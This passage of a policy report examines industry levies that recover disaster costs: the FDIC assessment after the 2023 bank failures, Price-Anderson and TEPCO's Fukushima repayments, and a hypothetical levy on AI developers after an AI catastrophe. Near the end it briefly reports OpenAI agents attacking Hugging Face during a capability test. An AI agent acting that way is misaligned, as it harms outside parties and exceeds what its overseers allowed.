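State regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank in California and Signature Bank in New York within 48 hours in March 2023. The FDIC normally insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and most of the money in both banks was above that limit. Depositors had begun to withdraw money from other banks with large uninsured balances. On March 12 the Treasury Secretary invoked an emergency power, the systemic risk exception, which let the FDIC protect every depositor at the two failed banks.

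The cash came from the Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks finance through regular premiums. By law, the FDIC must recover any loss from using the systemic risk exception through a special assessment on the banking industry. The FDIC therefore had money available before the failures and could replace what it spent through a levy afterward.

The levy covered only the cost of protecting uninsured deposits. The FDIC estimated this by multiplying each bank's total loss by the share of its deposits that were uninsured. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2023), it estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost $17.8 billion and included 88 percent of that, or $15.7 billion, in the levy. It also included 67 percent of the $0.9 billion loss at Signature, or $0.6 billion. This brought the total to recover to $16.3 billion, and the Deposit Insurance Fund bore the remaining $2.4 billion or so.

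The FDIC charged banks on the uninsured deposits they held on December 31, 2022, after subtracting the first $5 billion for each banking group. The quarterly rate was 3.36 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for eight quarters, or about 0.27 percent in total. A group with $100 billion of uninsured deposits would owe about $255 million over two years. One with $6 billion would owe less than $3 million, because it would pay only on the $1 billion above the threshold.

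This left 114 banking groups to pay. They made up 2.6 percent of all banking groups and held 81 percent of the industry's assets. The 48 groups with more than $50 billion of assets owed 95 percent of the money. No group with less than $5 billion of assets owed anything.

### The failed banks paid nothing

The FDIC did not charge the assessment to Silicon Valley Bank, Signature, or First Republic, a third large bank that failed on May 1, 2023. The FDIC had already subtracted the expected proceeds from selling the failed banks' assets when it estimated the loss, so the assessment covered only the remaining loss.

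The FDIC said it made the exclusion to avoid discouraging banks from buying failed ones. First Citizens, for example, had bought Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and loans. If the obligation had followed the deposits, First Citizens would have had to pay for Silicon Valley Bank's failure, and the next buyer of a failed bank might have offered the FDIC less.

The surviving banks could pay because most of them were sound. Banks earned $290.5 billion in the year to June 2023, so the assessment was less than 6 percent of one year's industry profit. The FDIC estimated that if the banks recorded the full two-year cost in a single quarter, the payers' income for that quarter would fall by 20.4 percent on average, and none of them would drop below the minimum capital requirement. Only two of the payers had been unprofitable over the previous year.

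The levy base could not shrink much because the FDIC had fixed it at a date before the failures. A bank that lost uninsured deposits afterward still owed the same amount. A bank that gave up its deposit insurance to escape the charge would have had to pay the rest of what it owed. Mergers had reduced the number of payers from 114 to 110 by September 2025, but the buyers took over the obligations of the banks they bought.

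### A moving loss estimate

The FDIC proposed the levy in May 2023 by a vote of 3 to 2, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC announces details of deposit insurance special assessment* (2023). It initially expected to recover $15.8 billion at about 12.5 basis points a year. The estimate later changed as the agency sold assets and settled claims. The March 2024 figure below is from the FDIC's web page on the assessment, and the September 2025 figure is from its *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), an interim rule that changed the last payment.

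| Date of estimate | Loss to recover ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 15.8 |
| November 2023 | 16.3 |
| March 2024 | 19.2 |
| September 2025 | 16.7 |

If the FDIC's March 2024 loss estimate had been right, eight quarterly payments would have left it more than $2 billion short, and it would have had to collect for two more quarters, as its 2023 rule allowed. The estimate later fell, most recently because some of the assets the FDIC had kept performed better than expected.

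Banks made their first payment in June 2024. By September 2025 the FDIC had collected $12.7 billion in six payments, and it expected the seventh to bring the total to $14.8 billion. An eighth payment at the usual rate would have raised about $250 million too much, so in December 2025 the FDIC cut the rate for that payment to 2.97 basis points. The last payment, of about $1.9 billion, was due on March 30, 2026.

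Even after that payment, the final cost depended on a lawsuit over $1.71 billion that Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company, SVB Financial, had on deposit at the bank and wanted back. The FDIC had included the full amount in its loss estimate in case it lost the suit. On August 28, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the FDIC could keep the money (Williams, 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*). The judge found that the parent's reckless investment strategy had cost the bank more than $5 billion (Archer, 2026, *Judge Says Risky Investments Wipe SVB's $1.7B FDIC Claim*).

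In September an appeals court also rejected the argument that the FDIC had lost its right to this defense by not filing a claim in the parent's bankruptcy (Russ, 2026, *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*). The August ruling could still change on appeal. If it stands, and the FDIC's other estimates do not worsen, the banks will have overpaid by up to $1.71 billion, or about a tenth of the levy. The FDIC would return the excess by reducing the banks' regular premiums, but only after a final judgment or settlement.

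The parent's creditors would then bear a loss that the surviving banks had covered in the meantime. This is the closest anyone connected with the failed banks has come to contributing, and it took a lawsuit more than three years after the failures. When the FDIC finishes winding up the two banks, it will either return any further excess or charge the same group of banks for any shortfall.

The FDIC has nearly finished collecting its levy. In June 2026 it proposed lower regular premiums, citing the financial health of the Deposit Insurance Fund (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*).

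### The banks' objections

Most of the 312 comment letters the FDIC received on its proposal supported it. This support is less impressive because the great majority of American banks would pay nothing. The objections came mainly from banks that would have to pay.

One commenter argued that the biggest banks had strengthened the system during the panic and gained nothing from the rescue, yet would pay a disproportionate share of the levy. The FDIC replied that large banks relied more on uninsured deposits and so had benefited most from its decision to stop the run. Uninsured deposits made up about half of domestic deposits at banking groups with more than $250 billion of assets, compared with a third at groups with $1 billion to $5 billion.

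The FDIC's figures give the objection some support. In the first quarter of 2023, uninsured deposits fell by about 8 percent across the industry but by only 2.1 percent at the eight largest, most interconnected US banks, and two of the eight gained deposits. Banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets had the worst losses. Still, six of the eight lost uninsured deposits, one of them nearly 17 percent, and nobody can measure how much they would have lost if the panic had continued.

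Some banks and members of Congress wanted the FDIC to base the levy on deposits at a later date than December 2022, so that regional banks would not pay for deposits that had since left. The FDIC refused because the December balances were the best measure of which banks had been vulnerable before the rescue. I think this was right, because a later date would have given the biggest discounts to the banks with the worst runs, and the rescue helped those banks most.

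Other banks asked the FDIC to exempt particular kinds of deposits. Some argued that deposits backed by collateral were unlikely to be withdrawn in a run, and others said the same of deposits from companies in the same banking group. The FDIC answered that collateral might lose value in a crisis and that related companies could still withdraw their money. It added that it had to recover a fixed sum, so any exemption would raise the bill for other banks.

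The last dispute was about timing. In January 2026 the American Bankers Association asked the FDIC to postpone the eighth payment until the lawsuit ended or collect only half of it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges FDIC to pause special assessment collection* (2026). The FDIC had chosen to collect first and return any excess later. The bankers' request looks reasonable after the August ruling, since the disputed $1.71 billion was almost as large as the whole payment, though the FDIC could not have known that it would win. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, called the 2023 rule flawed but supported the December correction because it would help banks pay the right amount.

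### Small rates and sound payers

Both levies are better evidence for a small charge than for the large one TRIA could require. Florida's two assessments together never exceeded 2.7 percent of a premium, while TRIA's mandatory surcharge could reach 26.9 percent after an attack in December 2027. Florida's charges were much closer to TRIA's discretionary surcharge, which is capped at 3 percent. But Florida had to keep collecting until it had repaid its bonds, and the Treasury Secretary would have no such obligation.

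Florida and the FDIC also used different levy bases. Florida charged new policies each year, so its base could grow with the market, but it could also have shrunk if people had left the state or bought less insurance. The FDIC used a fixed base that banks could not reduce, which works only if the same banks survive long enough to pay. TRIA's base would change with the market, as Florida's did.

Neither design would help much if the disaster ruined most of the payers. If the loss from the bank failures had been ten times as large, the FDIC would have had to recover $163 billion, or 56 percent of a year's industry profit. Banks might have been able to pay that over several years if their profits had held up, but losses that large would probably mean many more banks were in trouble, leaving fewer banks to pay the levy and less profit to pay it from. A levy on an industry whose own technology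 caused the harm carries the same risk, since the disaster could reduce every company's income.

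## Levies on the nuclear industry: Price-Anderson and Fukushima

Nuclear power offers the closest precedent for a levy on the industry that caused the harm. American reactor owners have agreed in advance to share the cost of an accident at any of their plants, but no accident has been serious enough to make them pay. Japan made most of its arrangements after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when the main payer, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was close to collapse. The Japanese state is still recovering its money and has so far got back less than a third.

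### A premium that reactor owners owe only after an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides two layers of money for victims of an American reactor accident. First, each reactor's owner must buy as much liability insurance as insurers will sell, which was $300 million in 2005, according to *Senate Report 109-99*, and is more today. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large commercial reactors pay a retrospective premium, which they have agreed in advance to pay only if a loss occurs. In return, the Act caps their liability. Some proposals for AI would copy this design.

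The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must adjust the premium for inflation at least every five years. Under the NRC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023), an owner pays at most $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, and at most $24,714,000 of that in any one year. Paying the full amount at the yearly maximum would take seven installments. The Act also allows an extra 5 percent for administrative costs, which brings the total to about $165.9 million per reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023).

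If 94 reactors paid, roughly the number now operating, the premium would raise $14.9 billion in total, or $15.6 billion with the extra 5 percent. But it would raise only about $2.3 billion a year, so someone would have to lend against the later installments if victims needed their money quickly.

Owners owe the same amount for every reactor, whatever its size or safety record. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.2 billion after an accident at a competitor's plant, with $494 million of that due in a single year. This gives owners a good reason to care about each other's safety, although an owner can't reduce its own share by being careful.

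The number of reactors paying into the system has fallen from the 103 counted in the Senate report to 94. At today's rates, 103 reactors would raise $16.3 billion, $1.4 billion more than 94 would. The inflation adjustment keeps each reactor's share in line with prices but does not make up for the share lost when a reactor closes. New or restarted reactors would add to the pool.

A serious accident could make reactor owners less able to pay into the pool when the NRC needed it. If the NRC ordered other reactors of the same design to shut down, their owners would still owe the premium but would have lost the income from those reactors. A regulated utility could probably raise its customers' rates to cover the premium, but a company that sells power at market prices might not be able to.

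### Proof that the owners can pay

When the NRC issues a license, and every year afterward, it asks the owner for evidence that it can pay deferred premiums. Under the NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, the owner can provide a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan arrangement, government securities held in escrow or a certified financial statement. According to FindLaw's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, the statement must show a cash reserve, or cash flow left after expenses, taxes, interest and dividends that would be available within three months. The NRC may also approve other guarantees.

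These guarantees vary a lot in strength. If an owner with a letter of credit goes bankrupt, a bank still has to pay. A cash-flow statement shows only that the company was earning enough before the accident, so it is the weakest proof if the accident then shuts the company's reactors.

If an owner defaults, the NRC pays the missing premium and the owner must reimburse it, under the agreements described in FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*. This means victims do not lose money when one company fails. But if the owners of ten reactors defaulted, the government might have to advance up to $1.6 billion and then try to recover it from bankrupt companies.

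The NRC has never had to collect a retrospective premium. Even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, cost far less than the first layer of insurance could pay. Price-Anderson therefore provides no evidence on whether dozens of power companies would keep paying for seven years. It does settle in advance who would pay and how much, which TRIA leaves until after an attack.

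### How Japan advanced the money

Japanese law did not limit a nuclear operator's liability for an accident, but it required operators to arrange very little cover. TEPCO received ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity contract with the state, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). It now expects to pay ¥13.8 trillion in compensation, of which the indemnity will cover about 1.4 percent. At the exchange rate used in Yamaguchi's *Japan says repayment of TEPCO Fukushima cleanup delayed* (2022), ¥13.8 trillion is about $94 billion, more than six times what the American pool could raise.

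In 2011, Japan's parliament created a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF), to cover the difference. According to Electricity Forum's *TEPCO establishes compensation plan*, the plan was to combine public money with compulsory contributions from power companies, and its stated aims included helping victims, keeping financial markets stable and maintaining the electricity supply.

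The government gives NDF special bonds, which NDF doesn't sell to investors. When TEPCO needs money for compensation, NDF asks the government to redeem some of the bonds and passes the cash to TEPCO. *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2024), a paper by Japan's industry ministry (METI), describes how the government recovers the money in later years from power companies' contributions, its own energy budget and other sources.

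TEPCO receives this money as a grant, so it does not owe NDF a fixed debt with a repayment date. Such a debt would probably have made TEPCO insolvent. NDF decides each year how much to ask for.

The most recent figures come from Japan's Board of Audit, which checks the government's accounts and reported to the cabinet on November 5, 2026. By March 2026, TEPCO had received ¥11.5 trillion from the state through NDF and paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation, according to a Japanese news report on the audit, 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Of that compensation, ¥7.9 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and ¥3.7 trillion to decontamination and related work.

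TEPCO's estimate of total compensation rose from ¥12.3 trillion in August 2021 to ¥13.8 trillion in March 2026, and the auditors expect it to rise further. The government raised the limit on the bonds from ¥13.5 trillion to ¥15.4 trillion in its 2024 budget. METI attributed ¥1.3 trillion of the increase to victims' compensation and ¥0.6 trillion to storing contaminated soil and waste.

### Who repays the state

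NDF pays the state its annual profit, which comes from four sources. All of Japan's nuclear operators, including TEPCO, pay a general contribution, and TEPCO alone pays an additional special contribution. The state gives NDF money for soil and waste storage. NDF can also sell its shares in TEPCO, but it has not sold any yet.

| Contributions for the year to March 2026 | ¥ billions |
|---|---|
| General contributions from operators other than TEPCO | 127.1 |
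| TEPCO's general contribution | 67.5 |
| TEPCO's special contribution | 40.0 |
| Total | 234.6 |

More than half of the money comes from companies that had no part in the accident. Their benefit is less clear than that of the banks that paid the FDIC's levy, which gained from the rescue of depositors. A power company in the south of Japan gained the promise of similar help if one of its own reactors failed, and the payments to Fukushima's evacuees may also have helped to preserve public tolerance of nuclear power.

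Electricity customers pay part of the general contributions, because utilities could count them as a cost when setting regulated prices. TEPCO could not do this with its special contribution. On December 20, 2016, the cabinet adopted a new policy on Fukushima's recovery, which TEPCO's *新々・総合特別事業計画（第三次計画）に関連する参考資料* reprints. Under the reforms that followed, nuclear operators could also recover about ¥2.4 trillion through charges for using the electricity grid, over 40 years from 2020.

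The government argued that operators should have been saving for an accident since the first reactors opened, so past customers had paid too little for nuclear power. It could not bill those past customers, so it charged current and future ones through a grid charge, including those who had switched to retailers with no nuclear plants. TRIA's surcharge would likewise fall on companies founded after an attack. The grid charge raises about ¥60 billion a year, which reaches NDF through the general contributions, so grid users probably pay almost a third of those contributions.

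Taxpayers also contribute. The bond limit includes ¥2.2 trillion for storing soil and waste, which the state reimburses from its own energy budget, so about a seventh of the planned recovery is the state repaying itself.

### Collecting from a company with idle reactors

According to the audit, NDF had returned ¥3.6 trillion to the state, or 31 percent of what TEPCO had received, leaving ¥7.9 trillion outstanding.

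The accident took away much of the income TEPCO was supposed to use to repay this money. TEPCO lost the Fukushima plant and couldn't run its other reactors. In January 2026, it restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant for the first time in about 14 years, but a malfunction soon shut the reactor down again, according to The Japan News' *TEPCO's Restructuring Plan* (2026). TEPCO expects each restarted reactor to add about ¥100 billion to its annual profit. If that figure had held for all 14 years, keeping just two reactors idle would have cost TEPCO about ¥2.8 trillion, more than a third of what the state has yet to recover.

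TEPCO's special contribution has varied with its finances. It averaged ¥61.1 billion a year up to the year ending in March 2022. NDF asked for nothing the following year, when high fuel prices pushed TEPCO into a loss. It then asked for ¥230 billion, ¥70 billion and ¥40 billion in the next three years. At ¥40 billion a year, repaying the remaining ¥7.9 trillion through the special contribution alone would take 198 years.

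A flexible charge makes sense when the state needs the debtor to survive. A fixed payment in the year of high fuel prices would have deepened TEPCO's loss, and the state might then have had to rescue it again. But flexibility also makes it easy to postpone repayment, and the auditors have told NDF to explain its reasons when it asks for no special contribution. A loss doesn't automatically excuse TEPCO from paying. TEPCO reported a net loss of ¥454.2 billion for the year to March 2026, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026), yet NDF still collected ¥40 billion for that year. The loss came from more than ¥900 billion of charges for decommissioning the Fukushima plant, and TEPCO's operating profit had risen to ¥337.6 billion.

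TEPCO has to fund both decommissioning and repayment from the same profits. The government estimates that the accident will cost ¥23.4 trillion in total, of which TEPCO should bear about ¥17 trillion, according to The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). TEPCO is supposed to provide about ¥500 billion a year toward these costs. The most difficult work has barely begun. In July 2025 TEPCO postponed full-scale removal of one reactor's melted fuel from the early 2030s to fiscal 2037 at the earliest, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

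The general contributions have held up much better. They have stayed at ¥194.6 billion a year since fiscal 2021, although most of Japan's pre-accident reactors have never restarted. They held up because the electricity companies that pay them could replace nuclear power with coal and gas. Their customers still needed electricity, and many households had no other supplier until 2016. If the contributions had been a percentage of nuclear revenue, they would have fallen to zero between September 2013 and August 2015, when every reactor in the country was idle.

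There is an important limit to applying lessons from Fukushima to other industries. The accident discredited nuclear power, but people still needed electricity. A company that sold only nuclear power, and whose customers were free to leave, would have been a much worse source of money.

### Repayment by 2050, or by 2065

The auditors calculated when the state would recover the full ¥15.4 trillion, assuming TEPCO needs all of it. The date depends mainly on TEPCO's special contributions and the price at which NDF sells its TEPCO shares. The table uses fiscal years, which start in April.

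| Assumptions | Special contribution per year (¥ billions) | Gain on TEPCO shares (¥ trillions) | Recovery complete | TEPCO's contributions (¥ trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official targets | 50 until 2032, then 100 | 4.0 | 2050 | 5.1 |
| Special contribution stays at its 2025 level | 40 | 4.0 | 2054 | 4.5 |
| Share price stays at its 2025 level | 50 until 2032, then 100 | 1.0 | 2059 | 6.6 |
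| Both stay at their 2025 levels | 40 | 1.0 | 2065 | 5.6 |

Even if everything goes to plan, the state will finish collecting about 39 years after the accident, compared with about eight years for Florida after its hurricanes and two years of payments for the FDIC. The official targets also put off the larger special contributions until fiscal 2033, so today's managers and ministers do not have to deliver them.

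Recovering the money depends more on TEPCO's share price than on the special contribution. The auditors' figures imply that NDF's stake is equivalent to about 3.3 billion shares, for which it paid ¥1 trillion, or ¥300 each. To make a ¥4 trillion profit, NDF must sell them for ¥1,500 each, but the average price in fiscal 2025 was ¥614.9. A larger special contribution each year makes the shares less attractive, which reduces what NDF can earn by selling them.

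In the official plan, TEPCO's contributions cover only a third of the ¥15.4 trillion. The gain on shares would cover ¥4 trillion, and other operators, their customers and the state would cover the remaining ¥6.3 trillion. The ¥17 trillion that TEPCO is said to bear for the whole accident seems to include the gain on shares, since TEPCO's ¥5.1 trillion of contributions, about ¥8 trillion for decommissioning and the ¥4 trillion gain add up to about that amount. But the gain would be the state's profit on an investment that could have lost money, so it is generous to call it TEPCO's burden.

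None of the dates accounts for interest. The government raises the cash by borrowing from financial institutions for a year at a time, and it borrowed ¥7.9 trillion in fiscal 2025. Borrowing was almost free while Japanese interest rates were near zero, and the government paid only ¥50.8 billion in interest over 15 years. At the average rate in March 2026, about 1.3 percent, it would pay ¥101.9 billion in a single year. That is two and a half times TEPCO's latest special contribution, and nearly as much as its general and special contributions combined. The interest comes from the general budget, so taxpayers bear it.

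Japan could wait a long time for repayment because its borrowing costs were so low. At 4 percent interest, the US Treasury would pay $1.4 billion for each year it waited to recover the $36 billion from the earlier example.

The state has collected the levy every year and has not canceled the remaining sum, which is better than critics of such schemes might have expected. But it has repeatedly accepted slower payment. In 2022 it acknowledged that repayment was behind schedule, and AP attributed the delay to technical difficulties and TEPCO's worsening finances. The plan could change again. A Nippon.com report of December 4, 2026, is headlined *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz*. Partners could bring in capital and raise the value of NDF's shares, but they would presumably also want part of the profits from which TEPCO pays its contributions.

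### Should the state have kept TEPCO alive?

Supporters of the arrangement can point out that victims received their money and TEPCO kept supplying about 30 percent of Japan's electricity while it worked on the damaged plant. TEPCO continued to pay compensation even when it made losses. In December 2022, after evacuees had won several lawsuits, a government panel widened the compensation for mental suffering. By March 2026 TEPCO had paid another ¥348 billion to about 1.37 million people, over 90 percent of those it considered eligible. A company in liquidation could hardly have made these payments 12 years after the accident.

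There is also a case for making the public pay something. The *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011, Japanese Law Translation), which created NDF, recognizes the state's "social responsibility" for having promoted nuclear power. However, high courts that ordered TEPCO to pay damages to evacuees rejected claims against the government, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine of these cases.

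Critics answer that the rescue protected TEPCO's investors. In a normal bankruptcy, shareholders would have lost everything and banks would have written off part of their loans before anyone asked electricity customers for money. TEPCO's shares traded above ¥2,000 before the accident and have lost most of that value, but they are still worth something. State support also let TEPCO keep servicing its debts in full. If lenders expect the same treatment next time, they have little reason to charge a risky operator more interest.

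TEPCO's former executives have not paid either. In 2022 a court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13 trillion in a shareholder lawsuit, but the Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami. The executives could have paid only a tiny fraction of the sum, so the case was more about blame than recovering the cost.

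The best reply to the critics is that a simple liquidation could have repaid TEPCO's bondholders in full and left evacuees with very little, because Japanese law gave bondholders priority over ordinary creditors, including accident victims. But the state could have paid the victims itself and still put TEPCO through a court-supervised reorganization, as it had done with Japan Airlines in 2010. The airline kept flying while its shareholders lost their investment and its banks forgave most of what it owed them.

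Reorganization would also have had drawbacks. Japan was short of electricity in 2011, and its utilities relied heavily on the bond market. A TEPCO default could have made borrowing expensive for all of them, and they also had to pay the general contributions. Still, each yen lost by TEPCO's banks and shareholders would have been one less to recover from customers of other power companies, some of whom will still be paying the grid charge in 2059.

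## Recovering the cost of an AI catastrophe from AI developers

Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe and the US government spends $50 billion compensating the victims. Congress then orders the companies that develop the most advanced AI models to repay the money through a levy on their revenue. If the developer responsible is insolvent, the government could still collect from the others. But the levy would raise little if the whole industry had lost its customers or regulators had shut it down. Even if the companies could pay, the government might decide not to charge them because it considers them strategically important.

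### What a levy would raise

OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest developers to use as an example because they earn nearly all their revenue from AI. In September 2026, unnamed sources put OpenAI's annualized revenue at almost $70 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth*, 2026). Anthropic's was about $65 billion at the end of July, so their combined annualized revenue seemed to be about $135 billion.

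The OpenAI figure was too high. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that the real figure was about $50 billion, and that investors had applied the company's reported 70 percent growth to an earlier $40 billion estimate that didn't match its way of counting revenue. Quarterly revenue is a safer basis. Anthropic disclosed $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its filing for a stock market listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion, according to company documents reported in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. At that pace, the two companies together would bring in about $108 billion a year.

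| Combined yearly revenue ($ billions) | A 3 percent levy raises | Years to recover $50 billion | Rate needed to recover it in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 (early reports) | 4.1 | 12.3 | 18.5% |
| 108 (third-quarter pace) | 3.2 | 15.4 | 23.1% |
| 54 (third-quarter pace, halved) | 1.6 | 30.9 | 46.3% |

Interest makes this much worse. At 4 percent, the government would pay $2 billion in the first year on $50 billion of borrowing. A 3 percent levy on $108 billion of annual revenue would take about 24 years to repay the debt. If revenue halved, the levy would not cover the interest, and the debt would grow every year.

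But revenue growth would shorten the time needed to recover the cost. Both companies increased their revenue by nearly half in a single quarter. If their combined revenue grew by 20 percent a year from $108 billion, a 3 percent levy would raise $50 billion in under eight years, ignoring interest. A long levy on revenue therefore depends on the industry prospering after it causes a catastrophe.

Congress would also have to define which revenue the levy applied to. OpenAI and Anthropic may not calculate their annualized figures on the same basis, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. Google and Meta also develop advanced models, but they use them in search and advertising, where nobody can say exactly how much of the revenue comes from AI. Including them would make the levy much more dependable, since they could pay it from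 other income, but a levy on AI revenue alone would give them a reason to attribute as little revenue as possible to AI.

### Losses, cash and commitments

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. A 23.1 percent levy would have added $2.3 billion to that loss. A company with losses like these relies on investors' money to pay its bills, so it could pay a levy only if investors kept funding it after the catastrophe.

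Anthropic is in a much stronger position, despite its headline loss. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, mainly because bonds that convert into its shares had become more valuable, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). This accounting charge used up no cash. The operating loss for the same period was $693 million, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion.

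Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it raised about $79.4 billion from its stock market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private share sale to chipmakers and technology companies brought in $26 billion. These sums total roughly $237 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since September, so it could repay the whole $50 billion immediately.

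Anthropic has promised far more than that to other companies, though. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. They include at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a catastrophe halved its revenue, Anthropic could probably still meet the first year's commitments and pay the levy. It could not meet the remaining $826 billion in commitments unless sales recovered or its suppliers released it from them.

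The government would do better to collect quickly from a developer with a lot of cash and slowly from one without. With a 15-year levy on Anthropic, it would give up cash the company has now for a share of future revenue the company may not earn. A two-year levy on OpenAI might push it into bankruptcy. A single rate for the whole industry could not account for how much cash each developer has.

### The judgment-proof problem

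In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analyzed what happens when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court judgment against it is worth only as much as its assets. Suppose that a company with assets $A$ spends $x$ on precautions, which leaves a probability $p(x)$ of an accident that costs $L$. Society wants to minimize $x + p(x)L$, but a company that must pay for accidents minimizes

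$$x + p(x)\min(A, L).$$

If $A$ is smaller than $L$, the company spends too little on safety, because part of the benefit of that spending goes to victims it could not have compensated.

For example, a $300 million safety test might reduce the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected saving is $500 million, so the test is worth doing. But if the developer could pay at most $200 billion, the test would save the developer only $200 million on average, which gives it a financial reason to skip the test. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause also has too much reason to enter a dangerous business and too little reason to buy liability insurance, since some of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

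Whether today's developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the catastrophe. Anthropic could pay for a $50 billion loss but not a $500 billion one. Its $2 trillion market value on the first day of trading does little to change this, because the share price would collapse just when the company needed to sell shares to pay victims.

Insurance would not fill the gap either. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that Anthropic has promised some of its business partners uncapped compensation. After a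 catastrophe, those partners' claims would compete with the victims' claims.

An industry levy can still recover the money if one developer fails, but only by charging the others more or for longer. If either OpenAI or Anthropic failed and its customers did not move to the other, a 3 percent levy would take about 25 years to raise $50 billion from Anthropic alone, or about 42 years from OpenAI alone.

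### Where the levy would rank in bankruptcy

A federal statute gives the US government priority over other creditors of insolvent debtors, but it doesn't apply in bankruptcy court. Under the Bankruptcy Code, lenders with collateral have first claim on that collateral. Priority claims come next, including the costs of the bankruptcy itself, some wages and certain taxes. Ordinary creditors, including accident victims and suppliers, share what is left. In a liquidation, penalties that don't compensate anyone for a loss are paid after ordinary creditors, and shareholders come last.

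The levy's priority in bankruptcy would therefore depend on whether a court considered it a tax, and Congress calling it one would not settle the question. In *United States v. Reorganized CF&I Fabricators of Utah* (1996), the Supreme Court refused priority to a charge that Congress had called a tax, because it was in substance a penalty. A levy on every developer to refill the Treasury would look like a tax, while a charge on only the developer at fault would look more like a penalty or a claim for damages.

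A tax's priority in bankruptcy also depends on timing. A tax on revenue from before the bankruptcy has priority only if it is fairly recent. A tax on revenue earned during the bankruptcy counts as a cost of the bankruptcy and ranks higher, but that helps only if the company is still selling something. If Congress passed the levy after a developer had filed for bankruptcy and based it on earlier revenue, the result would be hard to predict.

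Treasury's recovery can differ by billions of dollars depending on whether the levy is treated as a priority tax, an ordinary debt or a penalty. Suppose a failed developer's assets sell for $40 billion. Secured lenders receive $25 billion and another $5 billion goes to bankruptcy costs and wages, which leaves $10 billion. The developer owes $10 billion under the levy and $90 billion to ordinary creditors, much of which could be suppliers' claims for broken computing contracts. If the levy is a priority tax, Treasury receives all $10 billion that remains. It would receive $1 billion if the levy is an ordinary debt, and nothing in a liquidation if the levy is a penalty.

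Ranking Treasury ahead of cloud providers would be fair if the government had already compensated the victims. But if some victims were still waiting for compensation, each dollar paid to Treasury would leave less for them. Congress could set the order of payment in advance, although putting a levy ahead of lenders who already held collateral would probably prompt a constitutional challenge.

### What the 2026 incidents show about demand

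In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its training. According to PYMNTS, it halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, and its head of safety said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it followed human intentions. Customers do not seem to have minded, since OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 percent in the third quarter, up from 18 percent in the second, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*.

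This is some evidence that an alarming incident does not by itself drive customers away, and that the industry could probably still pay a levy after a small accident. It is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe. The attack did little or no harm to OpenAI's customers, who could keep using the same products because OpenAI paused only training, which affects later models. News that it had shelved the new model came two days before the quarter ended, too late to affect the revenue figure. The company had also cut prices and was benefiting from strong demand for its coding tools, so revenue might have grown faster without the attack.

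Regulators might also take AI products off the market after a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, though they had no reason to do so with OpenAI's products in July. After the Fukushima accident, Japanese reactors that had nothing to do with it stood idle for years. An industry's steady record after minor incidents is a poor guide to whether a government will close it after a major one.

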